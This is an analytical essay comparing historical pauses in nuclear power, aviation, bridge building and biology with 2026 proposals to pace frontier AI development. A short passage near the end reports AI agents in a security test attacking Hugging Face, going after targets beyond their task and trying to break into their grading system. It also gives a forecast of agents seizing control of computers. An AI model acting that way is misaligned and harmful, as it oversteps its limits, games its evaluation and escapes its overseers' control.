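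The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim rules in June 1971 and kept licensing reactors. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rules at public hearings, which began in January 1972 and took up 125 days over the next year and a half. Some of the commission's own experts testified that they shared the critics' doubts. The final rules, issued at the end of 1973, required reactor makers to show, using deliberately pessimistic calculations, that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), 100°F lower than in the interim rules. At higher temperatures, the tubes react quickly with steam, and the reaction produces more heat and makes them brittle.

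In 1973 the commission also limited new reactors to 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity. This restricted capability work, but it came after the main increase in reactor size.

Planning for a small nuclear reactor in which engineers could simulate a burst pipe began in 1963, but they did not run the first such test with nuclear fuel until December 1978. By then, about 70 commercial reactors were already operating in the United States. In the test, the emergency water reached the core and kept the fuel well below the limit. The critics had been right that the evidence was inadequate, but the emergency systems worked better than the critics had feared.

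On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. A valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, without serious harm. Continuing to run reactors had therefore revealed the problem before the accident. An engineer at the company that made both plants' reactors had written a warning, but the industry failed to get it to the operators in Pennsylvania.

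The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, then stopped issuing new operating licences. It resumed licences for low-power testing in February 1980 and issued the first full-power licence since the pause in August, after working out new requirements for equipment, training and emergency planning. This short pause for understanding applied only to plants about to open. Most existing reactors kept running, though the commission temporarily shut others of the same make for changes.

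Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. The licensing pause after the accident explains little of the much larger rise in construction costs, most of which had begun earlier. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy economist Charles Komanoff found that the inflation-adjusted cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose 142 percent between 1971 and 1978. He attributed much of this to tighter safety rules. As the number of reactors grew, regulators had to make each one safer to keep the total risk from growing, and they often changed the rules while plants were under construction.

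Other researchers put more weight on management and design. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as supervision, rather than from reactor equipment. They also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although experience should have lowered costs. Safety rules accounted for only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. These explanations overlap, since a rule that forces builders to redo work also creates more supervision. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand added to the industry's problems, and utilities cancelled many orders before the accident.

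In the mid-1960s, there was no war, and utilities could have bought 500-megawatt reactors and waited for results from the first ones before scaling up further. Coal would have supplied most of the missing electricity, and the extra air pollution would have harmed people. But utilities might have avoided some expensive changes to half-built plants. By ordering early, they gained many large plants that ran for decades, but they often paid far more than they had expected.

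### The Lockheed Electra

The Electra, a four-engined propeller airliner, entered service in January 1959. One broke up over Texas that September, killing 34 people, and another over Indiana on 17 March 1960, killing 63. Both had lost a wing in flight. Investigators and members of Congress called for a grounding, but Elwood Quesada, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, refused. He ordered inspections and, within about a week of the second crash, cut the maximum cruising speed from about 325 knots to 275, and then to 225.

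Quesada did not yet know the cause. Lower speed reduces the force of the air on a wing and usually makes flutter less likely, so the speed limit was a reasonable precaution against several possible causes. Letting the aircraft keep flying still risked passengers' lives, as the Comet's return to service in March 1954 had.

Lockheed put hundreds of engineers on the problem, and NASA tested a one-eighth-scale model of the aircraft in a wind tunnel at Langley, Virginia. By May they had an explanation. A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, so when something knocks it sideways, its axis wobbles in a circle. A stiff engine mount quickly damps this wobble. If the mount is damaged or too flexible, the air can feed energy into the motion, as it did with the bridge deck at Tacoma Narrows. On the Electra, this *propeller whirl flutter* slowed as it grew until its frequency matched a natural frequency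 of the wing, which then shook until it broke.

Two engineers had described the whirling motion in 1938, but designers had not thought it dangerous in practice. Lockheed had tested the Electra for flutter with its engine mounts intact and found it stable, but had not tested it with a damaged mount.

Lockheed strengthened the mounts and wings at its own expense, for about $25 million. The agency lifted the speed limit on repaired aircraft around the start of 1961. No Electra suffered whirl flutter in the meantime, although one crashed at Boston in October 1960 after birds entered its engines, killing 62 people. Airlines kept about 130 aircraft in service, but a cruise that had taken two hours took nearly three at 225 knots. Passengers lost confidence in the Electra and increasingly preferred jets anyway. Lockheed stopped production after 170 aircraft, though it turned the design into a successful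 naval patrol aircraft.

Quesada could have grounded the Electra, as the British government had grounded the Comet, because airlines had other aircraft. A grounding would have removed the risk of a third crash during the two months before anyone knew the cause, and cost the airlines months of revenue. It would not have saved anyone from whirl flutter, but Quesada could not have known that in March 1960.

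### When learning in parallel worked

The ships and the Electra had stopgaps that reduced the danger before anyone could fully explain it. A stopgap is useful only if it addresses the real cause, which people don't yet know when they choose it. For the Comet, the nearest equivalent would have been a height limit, because flying lower would have reduced the pressure difference across the cabin wall. If Withey's figures are right, halving that difference would have slowed the growth of cracks 32-fold. But BOAC's committee did not suspect the cabin, and a jet uses much more fuel at low altitude.

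Engineers also had to learn fast enough to keep up with construction. Shipyards could change a weld or a hatch corner on ships they would launch within weeks, and hundreds of small fractures gave investigators plenty of steel to test. Reactors took years to build, so utilities had committed to dozens of large plants before problems could show up in the first ones.

Someone also had to make users apply what researchers had learned. Quesada could impose a speed limit on every Electra in days, but an effective steamboat law came 16 years after the Franklin Institute's report on explosions. That law did not cover boilers in factories or on locomotives. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which enforced high standards.

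Finally, each failure had to be small enough for the field to survive and study. The loss of one ship or aircraft did not endanger the others. The failure at Three Mile Island stayed small enough because the containment building held, even though half the core had melted.

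## What triggered the pauses, who enforced them and what they cost

These tables compare the stops in the earlier cases, including two long gaps that nobody intended as pauses.

| Case | Trigger | Who could enforce it | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron railway bridges, 1847 | Dee bridge collapse, 5 deaths | Nobody; officials could only advise | Full-speed trains on doubtful bridges | Building in cast iron | About 2 years |
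| Atlantic cable, 1858 | Cable died within weeks | Nobody; investors kept their money | Atlantic laying | Cables elsewhere | 7 years |
| Large suspension bridges, 1940 | Tacoma Narrows collapse | Washington State, for its own bridge | Long American spans | Use of existing bridges | About 8 years, mostly because of war |
| Comet, January 1954 | Elba crash, 35 deaths | The airline | Its Comet passenger flights | The aircraft's certificate | 10 weeks |
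| Comet, April 1954 | Naples crash, 21 deaths | British government | All Comet passenger flights | Rival jets | 4½ years |
| Box girder bridges, 1971 | Two collapses, 39 deaths | British government, on trunk roads | Some traffic lanes and unchecked projects | New bridges under interim rules | Months to years per bridge |
| Reactor licences, 1979 | Three Mile Island accident | US nuclear regulator | New operating licences | Most existing reactors | 11 to 17 months |
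| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Foreseen danger | Nobody at first, then funders | Two types of experiment | Other gene splicing | 7 months |
| Altered bird flu, 2012 | Foreseen danger | The researchers | Certain H5N1 work | Other flu research | About a year |
| Altered viruses, 2014 | Laboratory accidents, no outbreak | US government, as funder | New money for some projects | Exempted and private work | 38 months |
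| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Foreseen danger | Funders | Plans to make them | Mirror-molecule chemistry | Open-ended |

| Case | What people learned | Exit condition | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron railway bridges | Repeated loads damage cast iron well below its breaking weight | A commission's report | Not recorded |
| Atlantic cable | How to specify and test a cable | None; money arrived | Lost traffic, though not because of the inquiry |
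| Suspension bridges | How wind twists a deck | A steady model in the wind tunnel | $88,000 for tests, plus extra steel |
| Comet, January | Almost nothing about the cause | A list of modifications | Lost flights |
| Comet, April | Cabins crack from small flaws near openings | A redesigned, tested aircraft | £432,307 for investigations; lost sales disputed |
| Box girder bridges | How uneven plates and welding weaken a box | Each bridge passes interim rules | £5,000 to over £500,000 per strengthened bridge; delays uncounted |
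| Reactor licences | Weaknesses in equipment and training | New licensing requirements | Not separated from other rising costs |
| Recombinant DNA | The usual laboratory bacterium is safe, mostly learned later | Agreed safety rules | Little from the pause; perhaps 2 to 3 years from the later rules |
| Altered bird flu, 2012 | Little about the risk of escape | None stated | Not measured |
| Altered viruses, 2014 | Relative risks, but not absolute ones | A funding policy | 11 projects without new federal money |
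| Mirror bacteria | Too early to tell | "Compelling evidence" of safety | Possibly some future medicines |

### Deaths, costly failures and foresight

Seven of the eleven stops followed deaths or an expensive public failure. The other four were all in biology, and three of those began when someone foresaw a danger. Warnings alone rarely stopped engineers. The Dee bridge stayed open after one of its girders cracked, and the Tacoma bridge opened even though its deck had heaved during construction.

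AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (Korzekwa, 2020) looked for cases where people had tackled a severe, complex problem decades ahead, without much scientific support or feedback. It found no clear example among 20 leads, though six looked promising. Asilomar scored 5.7 out of 10, below Szilard's 7.2. But the survey took only 10 to 20 hours, and its scoring favoured people who acted many years ahead with little feedback. It is therefore better evidence that people seldom act decades ahead than that they seldom stop a year or two before trouble.

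The biological cases also suggest that whether a field pauses before an accident depends on the kind of danger. Biologists had a stronger reason than bridge engineers not to wait for the first accident, because an escaped microbe can multiply, while one bridge's collapse doesn't make others fall. Another possible explanation is that people had become more cautious by the 1970s. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, because all the biological pauses are recent.

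### One funder, regulator or customer

The Comet stayed on the ground after April 1954 because no airline could carry passengers in it without a certificate. British ministers could restrict the use of trunk road bridges because their department controlled them, and its funding also helped. According to Hansard (1971), the department paid to strengthen trunk road bridges and gave grants for those on principal roads, while other owners had to pay for the work themselves.

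Korzekwa suggests that a regulator's stop tends to last because people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly ever for refusing something that would have gone well. The same incentive can keep a restriction in place after the reason for it has weakened, as arguably happened with the recombinant DNA rules in 1977 and 1978. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* adds that the people who won a temporary ban are usually still influential when it is due to expire. It correctly cites the 1974 moratorium as a ban that was followed by stricter rules, but wrongly says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA experiments.

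The same moratorium is the main counterexample. A small field seems to have observed it for seven months with little enforcement by funders. A voluntary stop might not have lasted as long as the Comet's grounding.

A single body in control can still change its policy. The American government changed direction on altered viruses three times in eleven years. Such a body's control is also limited to its jurisdiction, so the British government could ground every British Comet but had no authority over Boeing.

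### Failures that engineers could reproduce

In April 1954 TIME's *Comet on the Bench* reported that British airmen suspected exploding fuel or a leaking hydraulic line, while others blamed controls that gave the pilot no feel of the aircraft. The article did not mention the cabin wall. By 24 June, tests in a tank at Farnborough had exposed the wall's weakness by aging a Comet nearly 40 times as fast as airline service would, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*. Lockheed and NASA explained the Electra crashes about as quickly by testing a model in a wind tunnel. Researchers could not start a pandemic to measure the danger of an altered virus, and experts still disagreed about that danger after three years.

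This comparison somewhat overstates the value of testing, because the Comet investigators also had unusual support, more than the committee that studied the Elba crash. Churchill declared that the cost of solving the mystery "must be reckoned in neither money nor manpower".

A test also covers only what the tester thinks to include. De Havilland's own cabin test gave a reassuring result because the company had accidentally strengthened the section it tested. In his book on failed bridges, the engineer Joachim Scheer found hardly any modern failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), a review of the book, explains that the designers had either never considered what caused the failure or had been rash. An engineer who has not considered the sideways force of footsteps will leave it out of tests as well as calculations.

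So reproducible failures do seem to speed up understanding, but mostly after an accident has shown investigators where to look.

### Cautious rules before a complete theory

Bridge engineers and biologists accepted extra expense or inconvenience instead of waiting for a full explanation. Engineers began building long suspension bridges again, with deep trusses, about twenty years before Scanlan's method for predicting flutter. Box girder bridges reopened under rules that were partly guesses. Biologists agreed on containment before they knew whether their bacteria were dangerous.

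The two Comet stops show that caution helps only if it covers the real cause, even by luck. By March 1954 engineers had modified everything they suspected, but none of the changes protected the cabin. Deep bridge trusses had a long record of resisting wind, but nobody had similar evidence that the Comet's new armour plates would prevent another crash like the one off Elba. After the second crash de Havilland stopped production, and one executive told TIME that the company would not go back to making Comets until it knew the cause.

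Cautious rules can also remove the advantages that made a design attractive. In May 1972, the MP Duffy asked how much of the box girder's expected savings in weight and price would remain by the time the committee reported (Hansard, 1972). Ministers thought most of them would. Demand for steel bridges fell anyway, for several reasons whose effects nobody has separated.

### A major bridge collapse every thirty years

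Sibly's doctoral thesis of 1977 was called *The Prediction of Structural Failures*. He studied four kinds of metal bridge, each of which had ended in a famous collapse:

- The Dee bridge, a trussed cast-iron girder, fell in 1847.
- The Tay Bridge in Scotland, a truss bridge, fell in a storm in 1879 with a train carrying 75 passengers. Its engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force it might have met that night.
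- The Quebec Bridge in Canada, a cantilever, collapsed during construction in 1907. Only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived. Its main span of 1,800 feet would have been the longest of its type.
- The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge fell in 1940.

The 1970 box girder collapses made a fifth entry. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, an average of almost 31.

Sibly and his adviser Walker blamed the way a profession forgets the limits of a design method after a run of successes. They suggested a "communication gap" between generations, since thirty years is roughly long enough for the engineers who knew those limits to retire.

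Petroski, who popularised the idea in American Scientist, described how a collapse could also lead engineers to adopt another type of bridge. After the Tay disaster, the engineers of the Forth Bridge near Edinburgh chose a massive cantilever, and others copied it. After the Quebec collapse, engineers preferred suspension bridges for the longest spans. With each new type, engineers would then have gone through caution, success and overconfidence again.

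In the 1990s Petroski used the pattern to make a prediction. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported it as a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge somewhere in the world in or around 2000. No such failure occurred, and Petroski instead counted swaying footbridges, a type he had not named in advance.

After a large road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the date "might still be in the range", though he had not yet studied the collapse. Brady reports that he later excluded it, reasonably, because the cause was a set of undersized connecting plates and not a new kind of behaviour. But Michael Barone, in CBS News' *Bridge Inspection And Testing*, had meanwhile noticed that the bridge was built in 1967, which also roughly fit the thirty-year interval. If either the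 construction date or the collapse date can count, it is hard to find a bridge that doesn't fit.

A match with the 30-year cycle is weak evidence for it. If a failure up to seven years early or late still counts, 15 of every 30 years qualify, so a collapse in a randomly chosen year would fit half the time.

The 1970 collapses are also weak support for the hypothesis. Sibly and Walker published it in 1977, when bridge engineers already knew about Milford Haven and Melbourne. Petroski, in a book that Barone quotes, nevertheless wrote that they had tested it by looking for failures around 1970. The only prediction made before the event was the one for 2000, and it was wrong about the type of bridge.

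The choice of cases raises further doubts. Petroski himself says that none of the Tay Bridge's spans exceeded what engineers had already built, so it is a poor example of stretching a design. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio fell in December 1967 and killed 46 people, more than the two 1970 collapses together. Its cause doesn't fit the cycle, though its date fits nearly as well as theirs. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* quotes the official finding that corrosion and repeated loading had slowly cracked one steel link over 40 years.

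Sibly and Walker's account of how designers forget the limits of a method is still useful, and the histories of Tacoma and the box girders support it. The thirty-year interval is probably a coincidence. Petroski regarded 2030 as the next test and thought cable-stayed bridges were again the most likely to fail. One collapse near that date would add very little evidence unless people had agreed beforehand which dates, bridge types and causes would count.

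### How to estimate what a pause cost

The calculation looks simple:

net cost = benefits lost through delay + spending on checks and changes − harm avoided

Every term in the cost estimate depends on what would have happened without the pause. Nobody observed that, so the estimator has to describe it before adding anything up. An accident may already have frightened customers or revealed a fault that needed fixing anyway, and those losses are due to the accident rather than the pause.

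Wars and markets make it hard to tell what would have happened without a pause. The land speed record, though outside the main cases, is an example. AI Impacts notes that nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and that rapid progress resumed only in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines. The Second World War interrupted record attempts, but it also sped up the development of the jet engine. Anyone who blames the interruption for 24 lost years has to estimate when jet engines would have become available without the war.

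The loss from a pause also depends on whether the field catches up afterwards. A pause means a few years of lost benefits, and the losses continue unless progress then speeds up enough to return to its old path. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only the land speed record growing faster after an outside interruption, and even that did not quite regain its earlier trend. This suggests that catching up is rare, but many of the graphs had no clear trend, and few if any of the interruptions were pauses for understanding.

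The accidents a pause prevented are the hardest part of its effect to estimate. Petroski told Discover that when something succeeds, people credit good design rather than luck. He suggested that if the Titanic had missed its iceberg, shipbuilders would have made even larger liners, perhaps without lifeboats. A successful pause, by contrast, gets too little credit because nobody can identify the people it saved.

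The cost of a pause depends on whose losses are counted. When an airline buys a Boeing instead of a Comet, Britain loses a sale and the United States gains one, while the passengers get a jet either way. Britain might reasonably count the whole sale as a loss, but worldwide the American gain offsets most of it. Rivals can also gain knowledge. New Atlas' *The Comet, the 707, and the disaster that shaped the Jet Age* argues that the Comet made the 707 possible partly by suffering its disasters first. Boeing later struck a 707 cabin with five large blades in public to show that it would leak without bursting.

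### The Comet grounding, costed twice

Enough figures have been published to calculate roughly what grounding the Comet cost. The high estimate below compares the grounding with what would have happened if the Comet had no fatigue problem. The low estimate compares it with keeping the flawed aircraft in service until another crash made the airlines stop. Pounds are converted to dollars at the 1954 rate of $2.80 to the pound.

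| Item | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for Comet 2s and 3s | $71 million | $0 |
| BOAC's lost fares | $66 million | $3.6 million |
| Later sales lost to Boeing | $227 million | $0 |
| Investigations | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Aircraft saved from a further crash | $0 | −$1.4 million |
| Total | About $365 million | About $2 million, before counting lives saved |

TIME valued the orders for 33 Comet 2s at $46 million and those for 11 Comet 3s at $25 million. It also reported that BOAC was losing $280,000 a week in fares because it had closed its South American routes. The high estimate assumes that this loss continued for 234 weeks, until the Comet 4 entered service, and that de Havilland could have sold 100 more aircraft at the Comet 3's price. Those 100 aircraft are about a tenth of New Atlas's figure for civilian 707s, though Smithsonian magazine counts only 855. The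 cost of the investigations comes from the Auditor-General's report, as summarised in The Press' *£3,000,000 Plane Abandoned* (1956).

In the low estimate, de Havilland would have lost its orders because of the fault even without a grounding, and another crash would have required the same investigation. The grounding therefore cost only the fares BOAC could have earned before that crash, assumed to be thirteen weeks' worth because that is roughly the time between the Elba and Naples crashes. Another crash would also have destroyed an aircraft worth about $1.4 million, the average price of a Comet 2, and probably killed at least 20 people. With any reasonable value placed on those lives, the grounding was a net gain.

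The high estimate is too high even on its own assumptions, because it adds up sales and fares without subtracting the cost of building and flying the aircraft. BOAC also recovered some of its business. A minister told the Commons in December 1955 that the airline had lost a fifth of its planned capacity, but that partner airlines had helped and new aircraft were on order, including 19 Comet 4s (Hansard, 1955). According to Smithsonian magazine, most American airlines had shown little interest in jets, so de Havilland may have had fewer customers to lose than the later success of the 707 suggests.

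The low estimate leaves out some damage. In July 1954 the Minister of Supply confirmed that skilled workers were leaving factories where Comet work had stopped (Hansard, 1954), though they would probably have left after another crash too.

Government purchases complicate both estimates. Hansard (1958) records that the government bought 29 Comets for more than £9 million, excluding engines. Some were for fatigue tests and 13 went to the Royal Air Force. Frank Beswick, an opposition MP, called the purchases a rescue of the company, while the minister insisted that the tests were necessary. Either way, the payments moved some of de Havilland's loss to taxpayers, so adding them to the cancelled orders would count part of that loss twice.

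Another MP cited de Havilland's record profits in 1955 as a sign that the company had benefited from the affair. The profits are weak evidence of this because, as the minister replied, the group had many businesses besides making aircraft (Hansard, 1956).

The $365 million and $2 million estimates differ mostly because they use different comparisons. The higher one overestimates the cost of the flaw, while the lower one is closer to the cost of the grounding, which is what someone deciding whether to ground an aircraft needs to know.

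### Cases that nobody remembers

Judging whether pausing is wise requires examples of four outcomes: people paused and the danger was real, they paused and it was not, they continued and met disaster, and they continued safely. Histories record many disasters but very few decisions to continue that ended safely.

Histories that record failures more often than successes can make stretching a design look much riskier than it is. Suppose engineers stretch a proven design 1,000 times and it fails 20 times, a rate of 2 percent. If historians record all 20 failures but only 10 of the successes, two-thirds of the recorded attempts are failures, and a reader would conclude that stretching a design usually ends in disaster.

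Better records reduce the problem but can create another, because a high count may reflect more diligent reporting rather than more failures. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail?* discusses an American database of bridge failures in which New York State has a high count. New York ran the database and probably reported its own failures more diligently. Iowa's count was high because the Mississippi and Missouri floods of 1993 caused a sharp rise in failures that year.

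Lists of successful foresight have the same bias. The researcher Carl Shulman helped compile examples of people who had acted on predictions ten or more years ahead. He warned, in a comment on the essay *Can we know what to do about AI?*, that many of the examples were known because the predictions had been prescient or influential. People who acted on bad forecasts, or on good ones that nobody noticed, are less likely to appear on such a list.

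A fairer study would choose its cases before looking at how they turned out, such as every airliner type certified in a given decade. AI Impacts came closer by starting from graphs that other people had compiled for other reasons. But a technology that was abandoned during a pause is unlikely to have a long graph of its progress, so even that collection probably overrepresents technologies that survived.

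The bias probably affects the number of stops prompted by foresight more than any other figure in the tables. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous experiment may leave no record of it. Janet Mertz gave one up in 1971, and historians know about it largely because gene splicing became famous soon afterwards.

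## The use of these cases in the debate on slowing AI

The biologists' moratorium of 1974 came up early in the AI debate. In 2015, Grace wrote a report on Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. She wanted to know whether people preparing for AI's dangers were attempting something that hardly ever succeeds, and was not proposing that anyone pause AI.

Grace asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made such work look unpromising to him, and settled on six features: the danger is unprecedented, few eminent scientists are worried about it, the prediction rests on complicated reasoning, the remedy is useful only if the danger is real, people get little feedback on whether the remedy is working, and they begin at least fifteen years ahead.

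She then checked how many of these features Asilomar shared. The reasoning at Asilomar was about as speculative as it is for AI, and most of the remedies were just as narrow. But existing precautions against microbes, such as gloves and quarantine, would probably help with new ones too, whereas nobody had a tested policy for a world governed by machines. The biologists' leaders were also among the most respected people in their field, while in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk.

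In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading AI company stopped. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, citing human cloning and gain-of-function research among its examples. Gain-of-function research was an awkward choice, since the American government had lifted its funding pause in 2017 while the risk was still in dispute.

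Amodei compares looking for dangers in the models of 2023, which could hardly deceive anyone or attack computers, to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He also complains that nobody could say what the extra time was for. This is slightly unfair to the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which proposed that laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. But the laboratories would have been writing rules for behaviour they could not yet observe, and the letter set a length for the pause without saying what had to be achieved before work resumed.

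### The proposals of 2026

By July 2026, far more AI researchers were worried about AI than in 2015. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI's capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask for a pause.

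Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, similar to how bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

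Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation for pacing AI development. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment.

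These measures would delay dangerous capabilities by much less than a year or two. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives model estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates suggest that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

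The waiting periods would have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. By this estimate, the 60-day wait would provide about a third of the shorter delay Amodei hoped for.

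These forecasts depend on a model of events that nobody has seen, and they measure only the time gained. Two or three days is a fair measure of whether the delay slows the field, but a company could still learn a good deal about alignment in six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the sensible thing is to stop.

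Outsiders can't yet tell whether the delay was real. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

### Agreed limits, and how to measure them

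OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

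The company's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

loss = −(average of ln *p*), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the sum is the same.)

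Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. That would be a pause for understanding in the full sense. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

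Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to a limit based on loss alone. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

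*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more of that training, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit moved.

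Bridge engineers would have had similar trouble with a limit on span. The Golden Gate Bridge's span was 50% longer than that of Tacoma Narrows, but it stood because the danger came from how easily the deck twisted. A limit on loss would still be better than no limit if developers combined it with other measures, and both Pachocki and Kaplan seem to want such a combination.

### Where the comparison is strong

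People who apply the historical cases to AI start from the claim that capability is advancing faster than understanding. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Developers are therefore moving much faster than before into ranges they have not tried.

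Kaplan notes that loss lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a sceptic can answer that they have some understanding of what they are building. But a forecast of a model's strength does not predict how it will behave. Similarly, Moisseiff could calculate very well how the Tacoma bridge would carry traffic, but his calculations left out the effect of wind.

One warning came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Amodei was struck that they went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could seize control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

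Nobody was hurt in July, and the economic damage was small. Shipyards and airlines continued after far worse events, and AI companies could do the same. But if Amodei's forecast is right, an AI failure would spread, more like an escaped microbe than a broken ship. His estimate of 6 to 12 months is a personal judgement, though, and nobody can test it the way engineers tested an aircraft cabin.

Few companies lead AI development, just as few laboratories were splicing genes in 1974. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down.

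But agreeing in public is easy. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example, and describes the obstacle as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

In his AI Impacts study of technologies that people chose not to pursue, Korzekwa gives another reason for doubt. Scientists kept geoengineering research rare by treating it as taboo while the field was small, but the taboo was fragile. After the editor of one major climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already has a huge literature and many people with careers in it, so disapproval alone probably won't restrain it.

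### Rival states and the time an agreement can last

In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said a pause was impossible because America's adversaries would keep building AI. He still thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead could cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He argues that the United States should pause research first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it can without losing.

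*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how long the United States could pause before losing its lead, suggests that a paused leader has more time than its lead implies. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to draw level.

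An agreement for both sides to stop has a different weakness. Both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so either could advance faster if it cheated later, even if the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. A country with less time to respond to cheating needs more monitoring to deter it, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

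| Version of Gan's example | How long both countries still gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. None of these versions lasts that long, though a combination of cheaper monitoring, faster responses and joint safety work might. Gan stresses that his inputs are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's own judgements. The dates are less reliable than the general finding that a pause becomes harder to sustain unless monitoring improves during it.

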